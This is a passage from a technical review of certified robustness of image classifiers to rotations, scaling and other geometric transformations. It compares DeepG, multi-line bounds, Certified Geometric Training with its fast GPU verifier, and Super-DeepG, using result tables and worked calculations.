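| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 155 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 74 | 8 | 21 | 65 | 78 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 72 | 4 | 0 | 39 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 79 | 3 | 0 | 43 | 163 |

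For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, DeepG proved 65 of the 74 correctly classified images robust, and the random attack fooled the classifier on 8, leaving one undecided. DeepG did much worse on combinations of transformations. In the last two rows, about 40 per cent of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images remained undecided, even with very small changes.

The 12 undecided images in the first row turned out to be robust. When Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG on the same task with pieces of 1 degree instead of 6, it proved all 98 images robust. The time rose from 48 to 211 seconds per image on their older 20-core processor.

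Balunović and colleagues gave DeepG and the interval method the same pieces and roughly the same computing time, which the interval method used to refine its bounds within each piece. This makes the comparison less fair than it looks, because the results don't show what a much faster interval method could prove with thousands of smaller pieces.

With only 100 images, chance also matters. The standard error for 65 out of 100 is nearly 5 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two methods means little unless both were tested on the same images.

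### Making a network provable without a verifier in the loop

Balunović and colleagues trained the networks in the table without a verifier, using randomly transformed images and PGD against pixel noise. They chose this combination by comparing training methods on MNIST, with shifts of up to 2 pixels horizontally and vertically. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Training | Fooled | Proved with intervals | Proved by DeepG |
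|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| PGD against noise | 45.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| Random shifts | 4.0 | 0.0 | 46.5 |
| Random shifts and PGD | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| Random shifts and certified noise training | 6.0 | 42.0 | 66.0 |

Training with random shifts accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success. Adding noise training lowered the attack's success by only three more points but raised the share of provable images by 30. This is probably because the lines enclose extra images around the shifted ones, and these resemble shifted images with noise added. A network that tolerates noise tends to classify them correctly too, so the proof succeeds.

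DiffAI, the certified noise training in the last row, is the only training method with which any interval proofs succeeded. It also lowered clean accuracy to 98.0 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent for random shifts with PGD.

### Two lines on each side

When a pixel's value rises and then falls again, one straight line above it and one below are a poor fit. Batten and colleagues allow several lines on each side. The lower bound is the highest of the lower lines at each angle, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines:

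max(a₁φ + b₁, a₂φ + b₂) ≤ pixel(φ) ≤ min(c₁φ + d₁, c₂φ + d₂)

For the invented pixel, the best lower lines are 0.2 and 0.1φ − 0.2, and the best upper lines are 0.075φ + 0.2 and 0.8. The average gap falls from 0.275 to 0.18. More lines wouldn't help here, because these four already trace the smallest convex shape around the curve.

The method first computes single lines as DeepG does. It then splits the range at the sample furthest from the opposite line and solves one linear program for each part. Each new line must bound all the samples, including those in the other part, which keeps the enclosed shape convex. The correction step is the same as in DeepG.

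Batten and colleagues need a verifier that accepts the extra lines, so they use VENUS. It solves a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU that could be either on or off gets a variable that is 0 or 1. This describes the network exactly, but in the worst case the solver must check every combination of zeros and ones, and each additional ReLU of this kind doubles the number of combinations.

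The first experiments used 50 MNIST images, one enclosure for the whole range and a limit of 30 minutes per image, on a processor with no GPU. These are the results for a small convolutional network:

| Transformation | Proved, single lines | Proved, two lines | Seconds, single lines | Seconds, two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation 10° | 20% | 48% | 1,447 | 1,044 |
| Shearing 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 1,548 | 1,044 |
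| Scaling 1.3 | 0% | 10% | 1,750 | 1,663 |
| Shifts 0.15 | 0% | 32% | 1,767 | 1,397 |

The advertised gain of up to 32 per cent comes from shearing and shifts, where the method proved 16 more of the 50 images robust. The extra lines also saved time, since tighter constraints let the solver finish earlier. A two-layer network was robust only to changes so small that the pixel curves were almost straight. On that network, the gain was zero to six percentage points, and the method was slower.

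Batten and colleagues also report how often the solver found a counterexample, but some of these can't be real. On the two-layer network with shearing, the solver settled all 50 images with both single-line and two-line bounds. It reported counterexamples for 80 per cent of the images under the looser single-line bounds and 74 per cent under the tighter two-line bounds. At least three images therefore had a "counterexample" under the loose bounds and a proof of robustness under the tight ones. Those counterexamples must have been images inside the enclosure that no shear produces.

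The extra lines add little when the range is split. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, split into ten pieces, DeepG had verified 87.8 per cent of the correctly classified images. VENUS verified 90.8 per cent with single lines, at 38 seconds per image, and 92.9 per cent with two lines, at 28 seconds. For CIFAR-10 with rotation and shearing, DeepG had verified 54.2 per cent. VENUS verified 65.0 per cent with single lines, at 240 seconds per image, and 66.0 per cent with two lines, at 205 seconds. Batten and colleagues acknowledge that most of the improvement came from the more exact verifier.

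They avoid splitting elsewhere because every piece needs its own bounds and solver run. But on the MNIST task, DeepG reached 100 per cent when Cohen and colleagues used finer pieces, with single lines and the looser DeepPoly verifier. The piecewise method was also hard to reuse because it depends on a solver. Cohen and colleagues couldn't run it, so they had to compare against its published results.

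### The cost of one pass through the training data

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. At 78.18 seconds each, verifying all of them once takes

50,000 × 78.18 s ≈ 3.9 million seconds ≈ 45 days

An ordinary training epoch on the same machine took Yang and colleagues about 5 seconds. Their CIFAR-10 training schedule has 120 epochs, and the last 90 include a robust loss. At DeepG's speed, those 90 epochs would take 11 years. A thousand machines could do it in four days, but that estimate is for a network with only 45,000 neurons and excludes computing gradients through the verifier.

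Other settings are even slower. One pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images with shifts of up to 2 pixels would take 255 days. On Cohen and colleagues' older processor, DeepG needed about 40 minutes for each CIFAR-10 image, so one training pass would take nearly four years. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images against rotation would take nine days at 78 seconds each, which explains why the tests used subsets of 100 images.

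### Bounding the pixels and propagating the bounds

A verifier first bounds the pixel values, then propagates those bounds through the network. Yang and colleagues describe bounding the pixels as the main bottleneck, but Balunović and colleagues write that computing these linear bounds takes only a small part of the total time. Both can be right, because they propagate the bounds in different ways.

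Balunović and colleagues timed the two steps of verification on a V100 GPU, using two larger CIFAR-10 networks and rotations of up to 2 degrees. Computing the lines took 25 seconds per image on average. Propagating them with DeepPoly took 528 seconds for ResNet-Tiny (312,000 neurons) and 1,652 seconds for ResNet-18 (558,000 neurons), more than 95 per cent of the total time in both cases. On ResNet-Tiny, DeepG's lines certified 91.1 per cent of the correctly classified images, compared with 1.3 per cent for intervals. On ResNet-18, which was trained with DiffAI, the shares were 82.2 and 77.8 per cent, but the network's clean accuracy was only 40.2 per cent.

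During training, a program could in principle compute the pixel bounds once and reuse them in every epoch, because they depend on the image and the range of angles but not on the network's weights. With 20 pieces per image and four numbers per colour value in each piece, the bounds for the whole CIFAR-10 training set would take up about 49 gigabytes. Random cropping, which is standard in CIFAR-10 training, would prevent this reuse because it changes the image each time. Propagation, however, has to run again whenever the weights change. At 528 seconds per image, propagation for ResNet-Tiny would take 306 days per pass through the training set, even if the pixel bounds took no time.

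With interval bounds, by contrast, bounding the pixels takes far longer than propagating the bounds through the network. Yang and colleagues timed the interval calculation in Semantify-NN, whose rotation bounds are looser than DeepG's. Bounding the pixels of 128 CIFAR-10 images took 22.8 seconds on a CPU, while propagating intervals for the same batch through a small network took 0.0043 seconds on a GPU. Over the whole training set, bounding the pixels would take about two and a half hours and propagation less than two seconds.

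## Certified Geometric Training: a GPU verifier inside the training loop

Yang and colleagues redesigned the slow step, bounding the pixels, so that a GPU can do it for a whole batch of images at once. This cut the time for 128 CIFAR-10 images from 22.8 seconds to 0.0026 seconds. They call the verifier the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV). Their training method, Certified Geometric Training (CGT), uses FGV and was the first to train networks on sound bounds for rotation, shifts, scaling and shearing.

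### Following one pixel through the verifier

FGV replaces the angle or scale factor with an interval. It then does every later calculation in interval arithmetic, which gives the smallest and largest results that any values in the intervals could produce. In Yang and colleagues' worked example, the transformation scales a 3×3 image by up to 2 per cent either way. The top-left pixel is 0.55, the pixel to its right 0.50, the one below it 0.53 and the centre pixel 0.49. FGV bounds the new top-left pixel in four steps:

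1. It finds where the new value comes from. The pixel is one place left of the centre and one place above it. Dividing by a scale factor between 0.98 and 1.02 puts the source between 0.98 and 1.02 places away in each direction.
2. It computes the interpolation weight of every old pixel. The old top-left pixel gets a weight between 0.96 and 1, its neighbours to the right and below get 0 to 0.02 each, and the centre gets 0 to 0.0004. The other five pixels get zero.
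3. It stores only the nonzero weights, along with the row and column each one refers to and the number of weights that belong to each new pixel. For the whole 3×3 image, 25 of the 81 weights are nonzero.
4. It multiplies the stored weights by the image's pixel values and adds up the products for each new pixel. For the top-left pixel, this gives an interval from 0.53 to 0.57.

This interval is about twice as wide as it needs to be. The new value is a weighted sum of 0.55 and three smaller values, with weights that never add up to more than 1, so it can't exceed 0.55. Interval arithmetic lets all four weights take their largest values at once, and those add up to 1.04. FGV's bounds are therefore looser than the tightest box around the scaled images, which is looser than DeepG's lines.

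Only the fourth step uses the image's pixel values. The weights depend only on the transformation and the image size, so FGV computes them once and applies them to every image and colour channel in the batch.

Earlier programs skipped the zero weights from the start, which saves work but gives each pixel a different sequence of operations. FGV computes a weight for every pair of old and new pixels with the same operations, so the GPU can process all the pixels together. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 × 1,024 such pairs, and typically more than 99 per cent of the weights are zero. FGV then discards the zeros, so it does this extra work once per batch instead of once per image.

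Only part of the speedup comes from the GPU. On a CPU, processing one image at a time, the new algorithm took 0.11 seconds for the same 128 images. The algorithm in Semantify-NN, Mohapatra and colleagues' verifier, took 22.8 seconds, about 200 times as long. Together, the GPU and batching made the new algorithm about 40 times faster still.

### From every piece to one random interval

To prove an image robust, FGV cuts the range of angles into K pieces and runs IBP on each. The most direct way to train for this is to include every piece in the loss. Write L(φ) for the ordinary loss on an image rotated by φ, and L[a, b] for the pessimistic loss that IBP computes for all angles from a to b. The ideal loss is then

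κ · L(0) + (1 − κ) · (L[piece 1] + … + L[piece K]) / K

where κ sets the weight of clean accuracy, as in Gowal and colleagues' method. Because this takes too long to compute, CGT draws one random angle φ for each batch and uses

κ · L(φ) + (1 − κ) · L[φ − ν, φ + ν]

where ν is half the width of a small interval around φ. On their conference poster, Yang and colleagues describe this as a worst-case loss over "small, sampled regions". With ν = 0, the two terms are equal and CGT becomes ordinary random augmentation. With an interval as wide as the whole range, it would be standard certified training, with bounds too loose to be useful.

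For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, the training intervals are 0.001 degrees wide, so 20,000 of them cover the range. FGV takes about 4.7 microseconds per interval and image when it certifies this network, so bounding every interval for all 50,000 training images would take about 78 minutes per epoch, before any gradients. DeepG would need 45 days to verify the training images once, about 840 times as long. Yang and colleagues instead used one random interval per batch, and the whole epoch took 6 seconds, nearly 800 times faster than bounding every interval with FGV.

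With sampling, training might have been practical without running FGV on a GPU. At 0.11 seconds per batch, bounding the pixels on a CPU would add 43 seconds to each epoch, or about an hour over the whole training run. Semantify-NN's algorithm would have added about nine days. The GPU matters more for the final proof, which must cover every piece. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image against rotation takes 100,000 pieces. At the CPU's speed for single images, bounding the pixels would take about 86 seconds, slightly longer than DeepG needs for its entire proof.

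Because of sampling, the network also trains on very little of the range for any one image. The interval loss is active for 90 epochs, so each image contributes at most 90 intervals of 0.001 degrees, less than half a per cent of the 20-degree range. For the other angles, training relies on the network behaving similarly at nearby angles and on similar images. CGT also minimises an average over pieces, while a proof fails if a single piece fails. The guarantee therefore comes only from checking every piece of each test image after training.

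### Why the derivative of the rotation is never needed

A gradient attack on the angle needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the angle. CGT doesn't need that derivative because it doesn't search for a bad angle.

The pixel intervals are the network's input and don't depend on its weights, so backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, runs back through the interval calculations in the network's layers and stops at the first layer. Training never differentiates the interpolation formula, so kinks in it don't matter. Yang and colleagues note that the same loss works for any change described by a few parameters, such as blur or a colour change, as long as a program can bound each pixel.

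Training uses only the ordinary loss at first, for 30 of the 120 epochs on CIFAR-10. Then κ falls gradually from 1 to 0.5, and the interval grows from zero to its full width over 60 epochs.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent. The first pair is for the networks that Balunović and colleagues trained with PGD and augmentation and verified with DeepG. The number of pieces follows from the published interval widths. The last two columns refer to FGV.

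| Transformation | PGD, DeepG | CGT, FGV | Pieces per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 99.1 / 86 | 99.1 / 94.2 | 240 | 0.00045 |
| MNIST, shifts of 2 pixels | 99.1 / 77 | 99.2 / 89.8 | 6,400 | 0.0090 |
| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 99.3 / 34 | 99.1 / 92.6 | 3,200 | 0.0048 |
| MNIST, shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 99.2 / 72 | 99.1 / 96.3 | 16,384 | 0.024 |
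| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 71.2 / 65 | 80.5 / 63.2 | 100,000 | 0.465 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 68.5 / 39 | 70.1 / 51.0 | 64,000 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 73.2 / 43 | 71.3 / 42.3 | 640,000 | 2.725 |

FGV was between 60 and 42,600 times faster than DeepG. The speedup was smallest on CIFAR-10, where the proofs needed far more pieces. The time per piece varied little within each dataset, from 1.4 to 1.9 microseconds on MNIST and from 4 to 5 microseconds on CIFAR-10.

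DeepG's certified accuracies were measured on 100 test images, and FGV's on all 10,000. On DeepG's 100 images, the CGT network for CIFAR-10 rotations reached 65 per cent certified accuracy, the same as DeepG, and its clean accuracy was nine points higher. In the last row, CGT reached 49 per cent on those 100 images, compared with DeepG's 43, but a difference of six images is weak evidence.

CGT's largest gain is on the third MNIST row, where certified accuracy rose from 34 to 92.6 per cent at almost the same clean accuracy. The gain on MNIST rotations is less convincing, because DeepG's 86 per cent might have been higher with a longer run. Cohen and colleagues point out that smaller pieces make proofs more precise, and that DeepG does little splitting because it is slow.

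Yang and colleagues conclude that training a network to be provable and checking many small pieces with a loose, fast verifier works better than applying precise bounds to a network trained without them. Their MNIST results with several parameters support this well, but the evidence on CIFAR-10 is mixed. They don't report these networks' accuracy under attack, so it is unclear how much of the 17-point gap between clean and certified accuracy for rotation comes from real errors.

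### Other training methods under the same verifier

CGT with FGV differs from PGD with DeepG in both the training method and the verifier. Yang and colleagues also certified differently trained networks using FGV alone. In the next table, "IBP noise" means training on the bounds IBP computes for a box of pixel noise around each randomly transformed image. The noise is 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The table shows clean and certified accuracies in per cent.

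| Training | MNIST, shifts of 2 pixels | CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | CIFAR-10, seconds per epoch | CIFAR-10, GPU memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 99.4 / 0 | 83.7 / 0.04 | 5.1 | 74 |
| Augmentation and PGD noise | 99.4 / 0 | 76.7 / 38.8 | 7.5 | 83 |
| Augmentation and IBP noise | 98.5 / 82.6 | 62.2 / 46.4 | 5.4 | 235 |
| CGT | 99.2 / 89.8 | 80.5 / 63.2 | 6.1 | 236 |

FGV proves almost nothing about networks trained with augmentation alone. Comparing CGT with IBP noise is more informative because both methods train on interval bounds. On MNIST, their intervals have similar widths. IBP noise gives every pixel an interval 0.2 wide, while CGT's intervals are at most about 0.4 wide next to sharp edges and narrow elsewhere. CGT scored seven points higher, which suggests that setting each pixel's interval separately helps.

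On CIFAR-10, the boxes differ greatly in size as well as shape. A rotation of 0.001 degrees moves even a corner pixel by only 0.0004 pixels, so FGV's intervals can be at most about 0.0015 wide. Noise of 2/255 makes every pixel's interval more than ten times as wide, at 0.016. IBP training with much smaller noise might have reduced clean accuracy less and verified more images, so the 17-point lead doesn't show that the shape of CGT's intervals is responsible.

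In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) used FGV on CIFAR-10 networks they had trained with certified methods against noise, without any geometric transformations. They certified 1,000 images. In the table, "both" means training on L-infinity and L2 noise together, with the two losses weighted equally. The last row repeats the CGT results, which used a separate network for each transformation.

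| Training | Clean | Rotation 10° | Rotation 2°, shearing 2% | Scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise, 8/255 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 33.2 | 23.3 |
| L2 noise, 0.5 | 78.6 | 36.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 51.3 | 35.0 | 41.4 | 28.2 |
| CGT | 70.1–80.5 | 63.2 | 51.0 | 42.3 |

Training on both kinds of noise did better than training on L-infinity noise alone for every transformation, and Jiang and colleagues argue that robustness to noise is a basis for other kinds of robustness. CGT was still 10 to 27 points ahead. The L2 network's zeros are surprising because they are for smaller changes than the 10-degree rotation, but the size of the pieces probably explains them. Each piece of the 10-degree rotation is 0.0002 degrees wide, while the pieces in the other two experiments let pixels change by at least fifty times as much.

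CGT networks are much weaker against noise. With noise of 2/255, Jiang and colleagues certified 1.6 per cent of images for the network trained on 10-degree rotations, and 32.2 and 33.2 per cent for the other two CGT networks. Their own multi-norm method reached 61.2 per cent. The interval widths also explain this pattern. The rotation network trained on pixel intervals far narrower than the noise, while the other two trained on intervals at least ten times wider and resisted noise better, although their transformations were smaller.

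### Choosing the interval width

The width of the training interval controls a trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Yang and colleagues varied this width for two networks while keeping the certification pieces the same. The table lists each training width as a multiple of the width of those pieces, with clean and certified accuracy in per cent. Tiny ImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

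| CIFAR-10 width | Rotation 2°, shearing 2% | Tiny ImageNet width | Scaling 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5 / 45.6 | 1 | 28.5 / 9.4 |
| 1.5 | 71.8 / 49.8 | 3 | 26.9 / 13.6 |
| 2 | 70.1 / 51.0 | 5 | 26.1 / 15.2 |
| 2.5 | 69.8 / 51.7 | 7 | 25.4 / 16.0 |
| 3 | 66.6 / 50.8 | 9 | 25.2 / 16.5 |

Training on intervals as small as the certification pieces gave the lowest certified accuracy. Wider intervals probably leave some margin for parameter values not sampled during training. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy stopped rising when the intervals were 2.5 times as wide as the pieces, and clean accuracy fell steeply beyond that width.

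To find a starting width without training, Yang and colleagues draw ten random parameter values, run FGV on the training images and record the widest pixel interval in each image. They adjust ν until the average of these widths is close to a common noise radius, such as 0.2 or 0.4 for MNIST and 4/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The search takes less than a minute. The published interval for 10-degree CIFAR-10 rotations is much smaller than this rule suggests, so further tuning mattered there.

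### Training became faster than certification

All 120 epochs of CGT on CIFAR-10 take about 12 minutes on one A100 GPU. An epoch takes 18 per cent longer than with augmentation alone, but less time than with seven-step PGD. Memory use triples, though it stays very small for this network.

Certifying the finished network takes longer than training it. Certifying rotation takes 0.465 seconds per image, or about 78 minutes for the 10,000 test images. Certifying scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness together takes seven and a half hours for the same images.

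### Tiny ImageNet

FGV was the first deterministic geometric verifier to go beyond CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN7) and a WideResNet on 56×56-pixel crops of Tiny ImageNet images, with one transformation at a time. The table gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent and the certification time per image.

| Network | Shearing 2% | Scaling 2% | Rotation 5° |
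|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 27.3 / 18.7, 0.06 s | 26.1 / 15.2, 0.06 s | 26.0 / 13.1, 0.29 s |
| WideResNet | 35.5 / 25.7, 0.21 s | 33.1 / 21.3, 0.21 s | 32.2 / 17.4, 1.01 s |

The larger network did better on both measures for every transformation. Training it took 98 seconds per epoch and 34 gigabytes of GPU memory on a machine with four A100s. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, it classified 32.2 per cent of images correctly, and FGV certified 17.4 per cent of all images, just over half of those classified correctly.

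These accuracies are low for a classifier meant for real use. Speed doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since a one-second proof is practical. Yang and colleagues don't report the same networks' accuracy with ordinary training, so their results don't show how much CGT lowers clean accuracy. Low accuracy on this dataset isn't specific to geometric transformations. Earlier certified training against noise of 1/255, which they cite, gave 27.8 per cent clean and 15.9 per cent certified accuracy on a WideResNet.

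### Steering a car

The steering experiment uses driving scenes from Udacity's self-driving car dataset. A convolutional network takes a colour image of 66×200 pixels and predicts the steering angle, and the camera image may rotate by up to 2 degrees either way. Because there are no classes, CGT computes the pessimistic loss differently. IBP gives the lowest and highest possible steering angles for the sampled interval, and CGT averages their squared errors.

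Yang and colleagues compared CGT with training on randomly rotated images, with and without dropout. Dropout is a standard method that switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting. The certified error is the average distance between the correct angle and the farther end of the proved range.

| Training | Average error | Certified error | Width of proved range |
|---|---|---|---|
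| Augmentation | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Augmentation and dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

The certified error fell from about 98 to 8 degrees. For the first network, FGV could prove only that the steering angle lies between −90 and 90 degrees, and a range that wide gives about the same certified error whatever the network predicts. The 98 degrees therefore doesn't measure how much error a rotation can cause, and the network may well have been steady under rotation.

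For the CGT network, the proved range is 5.43 degrees wide on average, or 2.7 degrees either side of its middle. Adding 2.7 degrees to the ordinary error of 5.36 degrees gives almost exactly the certified error. About two thirds of the certified error is therefore the network's error on unrotated scenes, and the other third comes from the rotation and the looseness of the bounds. These are averages, so the bound for a particular scene can be much worse.

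CGT also had a lower ordinary error than plain augmentation. Yang and colleagues attribute this to CGT's regularising effect, since the task is prone to overfitting. Dropout reduced the ordinary error more than CGT did, but they didn't combine the two. Proofs took 0.11 seconds per image, with 4,000 pieces per image.

### Why more parameters are a problem

The total number of pieces is the product of the numbers for each parameter. In the last CIFAR-10 experiment, scaling and rotation need 400 pieces each, contrast needs four and brightness one, which makes 640,000 pieces to cover tiny ranges. If CIFAR-10 images could change as much as the MNIST images in the third row of the results (5 per cent scaling, 5 degrees of rotation, 5 per cent contrast and 0.01 brightness), covering the ranges would take 800 million pieces of the same size. At 4.3 microseconds each, these would take nearly an hour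 per image and more than a year for the whole test set.

A faster GPU would speed up verification by a constant factor, but adding transformation parameters or widening their ranges would quickly offset that gain. Dividing the ranges into larger pieces would help more, but this requires either tighter bounds or a network that can still be verified with looser ones.

Sampling avoids this problem during training because CGT draws one small box however many parameters there are. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 epochs took 6.0 to 6.1 seconds with one, two or four parameters. With more parameters, though, the sampled boxes cover an even smaller share of the possible combinations.

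Image size also limits FGV, which calculates the full grid of weights before discarding the zeros. The grid grows with the square of the number of pixels. A 56×56 image needs about 10 million weights. A 224×224 image, a common size for ImageNet, needs 2.5 billion for a single piece, which take up about 20 gigabytes with two four-byte bounds per weight. A program could build the grid in parts to save memory, but it would still have to calculate 256 times as many weights as for a 56×56 image.

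### Training on geometric bounds since then

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have improved on CGT by training image classifiers on geometric bounds, even though researchers still use interval bounds. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), every leading certified training method of recent years builds on IBP.

The most closely related work is *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026), which estimates a camera's pose (its position and orientation) from an image of a known object. The method pairs a network that estimates the pose with a model that generates the image for a given pose, then calculates a certified limit on the estimation error. The setting is narrower than image classification because the object's shape must be known in advance and the object must be fully visible against an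 uncluttered background.

Other recent work extends verification to more realistic camera movements, and CGT could in principle use it. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes sound bounds on pixel colours when a camera moves, for example 10 centimetres sideways, through a reconstructed three-dimensional scene. As with rotation, dividing the range of camera positions into smaller parts tightens the bounds but takes more time. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) deals with images in which several objects undergo several transformations.

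Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, verify networks against changes in a camera's position and orientation when the scene is mostly flat, such as a road sign or a runway. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the new pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, takes its value from

u′ = f · (f sin ψ + u cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ),  v′ = f · v / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ)

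where f is the focal length in pixels. Unlike a rotation within the image plane, this changes the perspective. Durand and colleagues bound each pixel with several straight lines, as Batten and colleagues do, and apply the method to a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible. They trained that classifier with data augmentation and without certified training.

FGV could handle the same formula by changing only its first step. Interval arithmetic can bound u′ and v′ as long as the denominator stays away from zero, and the weights, the sparse storage and the sampled loss would work as before. CGT could therefore train a network to withstand a turning camera with few changes, although each extra direction of movement would multiply the number of pieces needed for the proof.

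## Precise verification on the GPU: Super-DeepG and larger networks

Yang and colleagues built Certified Geometric Training (CGT) on loose interval bounds because DeepG's precise bounds took too long to compute. Much of DeepG's slowness comes from working in sequence. It gives each pixel to a linear-programming solver, then repeatedly splits the range of angles, and each split depends on the result of the one before. GPUs are fast when they can do thousands of identical calculations at once, so DeepG gains little from them. In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA introduced Super-DeepG, which replaces both steps with formulas that a GPU can apply to all pixels together.

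### Choosing the lines without a solver

The lower line that DeepG first fits to a pixel's samples must touch at least one of them. If it touched none, raising it by half the smallest gap would keep it below every sample and bring it closer to the samples on average.

Super-DeepG therefore tries the samples one by one. Suppose the line passes through sample p, with angle θₚ and pixel value gₚ. Only the slope a remains to be chosen, and the line stays below the other samples if

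a ≤ (gₖ − gₚ)/(θₖ − θₚ) for every sample k at a larger angle

a ≥ (gₖ − gₚ)/(θₖ − θₚ) for every sample k at a smaller angle

The average gap is

mean(g) − gₚ + a·(θₚ − mean(θ))

The average gap is linear in a, so the best slope is the largest allowed if θₚ is below the average angle and the smallest allowed if θₚ is above it. If no slope meets both conditions, no valid line passes through that sample. The best of the remaining lines is the one with the smallest average gap.

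The invented pixel from the description of DeepG had samples at 2, 3, 6 and 8 degrees with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The average angle is 4.75. The best line through the first sample is flat at 0.2, with an average gap of 0.225. The second and third samples both give 0.1φ − 0.1, with a gap of 0.05, and the fourth gives 0.15φ − 0.4, with a gap of 0.11. The winner is the line that DeepG's solver would find. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two ends of the slope range, which would select 0.15φ − 0.4 here. This is probably a misprint. Even if the program did the same, its bounds would be looser but still sound, because the next step corrects any line.)

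With P samples, a pixel needs about P² independent slopes. For one CIFAR-10 image and 20 intervals of one degree, computing them replaces about 123,000 linear programs, since each of the 3,072 colour values needs two lines per interval. Cohen and colleagues found that using more than ten samples brought no significant gain on MNIST rotations.

### A fixed mesh instead of repeated splitting

To correct the line between the samples, Super-DeepG cuts the whole interval into N equal cells at the start and lowers the line by

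c = max over i of [ e(mᵢ) + Lᵢ · w/(2N) ]

where w is the width of the interval, mᵢ the midpoint of cell i, e(mᵢ) the line minus the curve at that point, and Lᵢ a bound on the slope of e inside the cell. Super-DeepG takes these slope bounds from the program that Batten and colleagues wrote for their piecewise method.

If the invented pixel's range is split into ten cells of one degree each, a single slope bound of 0.1 for the whole range gives c = 0.125. Using a separate slope bound for each cell gives c = 0.1, exactly the true maximum error.

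This correction is as precise as DeepG's if the mesh is fine enough. The error at a midpoint is never larger than the true maximum, so c is too large by at most L·w/(2N), where L is the steepest slope anywhere. Choosing

N ≥ L·w/(2ε)

keeps the excess below ε, which is DeepG's own tolerance. For CIFAR-10 rotations in intervals of one degree, or about 0.017 radians, L = 22.2 and ε = 0.0001 give 1,887 cells. DeepG may need fewer evaluations, since it refines only the worst places, but it has to do them in order.

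The mesh grows quickly with the number of parameters. At 250 cells per parameter, it has 62,500 cells for two parameters and 3.9 billion for four. Smaller intervals need fewer cells, but Cohen and colleagues tested only single transformations, and only translation had two parameters. They report no results for combinations of rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness, where DeepG left the most images undecided.

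### How much faster than DeepG

The first comparison uses 100 test images for each task and the networks that Balunović and colleagues trained with PGD and augmentation. The last column gives Super-DeepG's time when it draws only ten samples.

| Transformation (interval width) | Proved, DeepG | Proved, Super-DeepG | Seconds, DeepG | Seconds, Super-DeepG | Seconds, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
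| MNIST, rotation 30° (1°) | 98 | 98 | 210.7 | – | 0.40 |
| MNIST, rotation 30° (6°) | 86 | 86 | 48.4 | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, scaling 2% (4%) | 98 | 99 | 4.3 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, shifts of 1 pixel (0.2) | 98 | 98 | 460.9 | 1.34 | – |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° (1°) | 65 | 65 | 2,389.7 | 7.58 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1% (1%) | 69 | 75 | 248.1 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, shearing 2% (2%) | 69 | 69 | 278.3 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

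With matching settings, Super-DeepG was between 27 and 526 times faster than DeepG and never verified fewer images. The largest speedups are partly due to a slow baseline. Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG on an older processor than Yang and colleagues, who had measured 78 seconds per image for CIFAR-10 rotation. Compared with those 78 seconds, Super-DeepG is 10 times faster, or 41 times with ten samples. On good hardware, its advantage is still large but probably closer to these numbers than to 526.

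The six extra images for CIFAR-10 scaling are unlikely to come from better lines, since both tools solve the same problem to find their lines, though they pass them to different verifiers. Cohen and colleagues also based the mesh on the steepest pixel across all the test images, so most pixels got a finer correction than DeepG's tolerance required.

Super-DeepG, which uses a single line on each side, also did better than the more elaborate bounds of Batten and colleagues, which use two. On MNIST rotations, their method took 28 seconds per image and failed to verify seven of 98 images. Super-DeepG verified all 98, at 0.40 seconds per image, by using intervals of one degree instead of six.

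### Networks trained for interval bounds

The second comparison is with FGV, on the networks that Yang and colleagues trained with CGT. Cohen and colleagues adjusted Super-DeepG's intervals until it certified about the same share of images as FGV, then compared how long the two methods took.

| Network and transformation | Interval, FGV | Interval, Super-DeepG | Certified, FGV / Super-DeepG (%) | Seconds, FGV / Super-DeepG |
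|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 0.25° | 2° | 94.2 / 94.3 | 0.002 / 0.17 |
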